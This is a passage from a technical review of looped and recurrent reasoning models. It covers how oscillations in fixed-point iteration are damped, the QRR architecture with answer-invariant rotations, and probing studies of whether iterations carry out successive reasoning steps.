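This damping leaves the fixed points unchanged, because z′ = z exactly when F(z) = z. It changes a multiplier λ to 1 + η(λ − 1). With η = 0.5, an alternation with λ = −1.02, which would otherwise grow, has a multiplier of −0.01 and disappears almost at once. FPRM lowers η automatically when its state stops converging. Movahedi and colleagues obtained the best average accuracy when they used this damping in both training and inference.

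Slow rotations are much harder to damp. With the multipliers in Kim's network, 0.9886 ± 0.1504i, even the best choice of η only reduces their size to 0.997, so the amplitude would take about 240 iterations to halve.

Park and Rusch measured how much such oscillations delay settling in FPRM and in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle solver that couples a fast and a slow recurrent module. They computed the multipliers at fixed points that decode to the correct solution, then kept the cases in which the slowest-decaying component oscillates. In FPRM this component flips back and forth, turning a median of 179.7 degrees per step. In HRM it spirals, turning a median of 3.9 degrees per step, or a full circle in about 92 steps.

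Their argument about delay is easiest to follow with one number u for the oscillating component and one number e for the rest of the state:

u′ = −ru,  e′ = ae + bu

With r = 0.98, the decay formula given earlier means that u takes 342 iterations to fall from 1 to 0.001. With a = 0.5 and no coupling, e would need only 10. If b = 0.148 and both numbers start at 1, however, the solution is

e_t = 1.1 × 0.5^t − 0.1 × (−0.98)^t

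The first term soon vanishes, leaving e to alternate at a tenth of the size of u, and e does not fall to 0.001 until iteration 228. Halving u at the start would save 34 iterations, and removing u would save 218. If r were 1, e would never settle. The same reasoning holds for spirals and for states with many numbers, as long as the remaining components decay faster than the oscillating one.

Park and Rusch ran this experiment on the trained models. They took a state close to the solution from a normal run, halved or removed its oscillating component once, and let the unmodified network continue. They used the multipliers and the coupling at the fixed point to predict how the rest of the state would respond and how much sooner it would settle. They fitted no parameters to the later run, and the predictions matched the measurements in both models.

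Removing the oscillating component's contribution lowered FPRM's median settling time from 218 to 162 layer computations, or by about a quarter, and HRM's from 768 to 672, or by an eighth. Park and Rusch kept only solutions whose slowest component oscillates, so these figures don't measure how often oscillation delays settling. These oscillations also die out when r is below 1.

### Suppressing the oscillation earlier in a run

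Near a solution, the decoded answer is already correct, so oscillation only delays the state from settling. Park and Rusch found signs that oscillation matters more earlier. They estimated the direction in which FPRM's state was alternating and halved all further movement along it. Final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points when they began before the decoded answer had stabilised, but did not change when they began afterwards. Removing a similar amount of movement along a non-oscillating direction lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

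The 95 per cent interval for the early loss is 0.6 to 13.1 points, which overlaps with the control's interval of 0 to 2.8. The early movement therefore probably matters, but it is less certain that it matters more than other movement. The intervention also halves any steady motion along the chosen direction, so the loss may not come from the alternation itself.

Movement could help by carrying the state away from wrong answers. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that when HRM failed on very hard Sudoku puzzles, its state sometimes settled at a fixed point that decodes to a wrong solution. In other failed runs, the state wandered or oscillated while the error stayed high. Many successful runs stayed near a wrong answer for a long time and then jumped to the right one within a step or two.

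Oscillation alone is not enough for a model to reason well, because a model oscillating around a wrong answer may keep returning to the same place. Ren and Liu made HRM more reliable in a different way, by training it on easier versions of the puzzles and giving it more varied attempts at each one. Together, these changes raised accuracy from 55.0 to 96.9 per cent.

### A rotation that cannot change the answer

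Park and Rusch concluded that a designer should not suppress every oscillation. Their model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), permits one kind of rotation that does not affect the answer. QRR groups the numbers in each token's state into pairs and treats each pair as a complex number. Rotating all of a token's complex numbers by the same angle preserves their lengths and the angles between them, and QRR's answer depends only on quantities that such a rotation leaves unchanged.

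Let T be the update rule, R the readout and g a set of rotations with one angle for each token. The design guarantees that

T(g·z) = g·T(z)  and  R(g·z) = R(z)

In QRR, rotating the state before an update has the same effect as rotating it afterwards. Ordinary attention would violate this, because the inner product of a query and a key changes when only one token rotates, so QRR first rotates the key to match the querying token's phase. It similarly adjusts the phase of the input before adding it to the state.

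Suppose the model reaches a state z* that the next update only rotates, so that T(z*) = g·z*. The following update gives T(g·z*) = g·T(z*) = g²·z*, and so on. Each token rotates by its own fixed angle at every update while the answer stays the same. If the lengths and relative angles within each token recover after a disturbance, this motion is self-sustained by the criteria used here, even though a disturbance can permanently shift one token's phase relative to another's.

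This rotation would count as unfinished computation under an ordinary stopping rule. QRR instead compares the updated state with the best-matching rotated copy of the current state and stops when the remaining difference is small.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Maze-Unique contains mazes with only one solution, and Mini-ARC contains small grid puzzles whose rule the model has to infer from examples.

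| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | Maze-Unique | Mini-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.4 | 74.5 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| FPRM, published weights | 91.5 | 86.4 | – | – |
| FPRM, retrained by Park and Rusch | 83.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 57.1 |
| QRR | 97.9 | 85.8 | 97.0 | 62.4 |

On Sudoku, QRR stopped after a median of 27 iterations, compared with 122 for FPRM, and 99.9 per cent of the answers it stopped on were correct. On 2 per cent of the puzzles, it had not stopped after 35,000 iterations. Each layer takes about one and a half times as long to compute as in FPRM, but QRR's median time per puzzle was still shorter, at 1.9 seconds compared with 5.4. On Maze-Unique, QRR needed more iterations than FPRM, with a median of 42 compared with 36.

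These results do not show that rotation improves reasoning, since QRR's design prevents this particular rotation from influencing the answer. QRR also differs from FPRM in other ways, including its use of momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. Without momentum, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 97.9 to 87.8 per cent. A version with a single shared angle for all tokens solved 91.3 per cent but never met its stopping criterion, which Park and Rusch attribute to individual tokens that keep rotating after the answer has settled.

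### Whether iterations are reasoning steps

The case that the motion is useful would be stronger if successive iterations carried out successive steps of reasoning. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Huginn by asking it short arithmetic questions and telling it to give only the answer. To calculate 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, for example, the model would need to find 6 before 7.

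For 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly, Lu and colleagues converted the model's hidden state into a ranking of possible tokens after each iteration. The intermediate and final results both rose quickly in this ranking over the first few iterations, with the final result ahead. Around the sixth iteration, the intermediate result overtook the final one in most examples. They suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but they did not test this.

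When Lu and colleagues recorded every layer, the ranks rose and fell with a period of four layers, the length of Huginn's shared block. This cycle again comes from the order of the layers. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models tend to repeat in every iteration the stages of processing that an ordinary transformer goes through once. The swings in rank also depended on how Lu and colleagues decoded the states. The fourth layer's state decoded to unrelated words when they applied Huginn's output matrix directly, but to numbers when they first passed it through Huginn's final layers.

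More iterations did little to help Huginn solve harder problems. Without written reasoning, it solved 3.1 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems with 4 iterations, 4.9 per cent with 32 and 4.6 per cent with 256. With written reasoning, it solved 25 or 38 per cent, depending on how strictly Lu and colleagues graded the answers. One possible reason is that Huginn's training updates the weights based on only the last eight iterations. In *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, Arike (2025) argues that this does little to train the model to form complex plans over many iterations.

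Small looped transformers can learn to work step by step. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave their networks the shuffled links of a 16-node ring, a starting node and a number of hops, and asked which node the walk would end on. Because the correct node after each hop is known, they could train simple classifiers, called probes, to look for it in the hidden state.

In a network with four layers and eight iterations, the nodes of an eight-hop walk appeared in order, at roughly one hop per iteration. A network with four iterations packed several hops into a single iteration. A network with sixteen iterations usually took one hop per iteration, finished by the twelfth, and showed no further hops after that.

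A probe can find information that a network does not use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that removing the features ranked as most important in HRM had no consistently larger effect than removing random ones. To test whether their networks used the information that probes had found, Sesodia and colleagues replaced part of the state partway through one walk with the state from another walk on the same ring. When they did this after the second iteration, two of three networks always completed the other walk. The third did so only if the replacement came after the sixth iteration.

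The ring is a closed loop, but the network moves along it only as far as the question requires and then stops, so the useful computation is a transient rather than an oscillation. These networks also receive a learned signal that marks each iteration, and that signal could be driving any repeating pattern in them.

Other results suggest that training determines what an iteration does. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) reaches this conclusion for looped transformers in general, and *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) points out that the same weights can perform different operations depending on the state. Sesodia and colleagues mention further differences that could explain the results on Huginn: Huginn was trained with a varying number of iterations, ordinary text has no known correct value at each step, and Lu and colleagues did not train probes.

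Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, describes a case between these two. A looped model with 30 million parameters answered questions that required chaining up to ten facts. The median iteration at which the correct answer first ranked highest rose from 1 for a single fact to 4 for ten, but the intermediate facts never became readable through the model's output layer.

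As in QRR, the state kept moving after the answer had settled. Once the correct answer ranked first, the state's direction almost stopped changing, but its length kept growing. The readout normalises the state, so this growth does not affect the answer. Lam-Muir first took changes in the state's speed as a sign of when the computation slowed down, but withdrew that interpretation after separating changes in length from changes in direction.

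Huginn can also hold an answer steady. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested it on an unfinished sentence about the capital of the country famous for sushi. The answer, Tokyo, was present by the second or third iteration and remained through the last of the sixteen. Ouro lost the answer at the end of each loop and derived it again in the next.

A long chain of steps also doesn't require a lasting oscillation. Movahedi and colleagues trained FPRM, which stops iterating only when its state has nearly stopped changing, to track the positions of five objects through up to 32 reshufflings. It used more iterations on longer sequences and reached 98.8 per cent accuracy at 128 reshufflings.

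Large looped language models may run too few iterations for an oscillation to have much effect. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied each layer only twice in their looped model with 20 billion parameters, because the benefit of further repetitions fell rapidly for the same training compute. In two iterations, an alternation completes one cycle, and a rotation as slow as the one in Kim's network turns only about 17 degrees.
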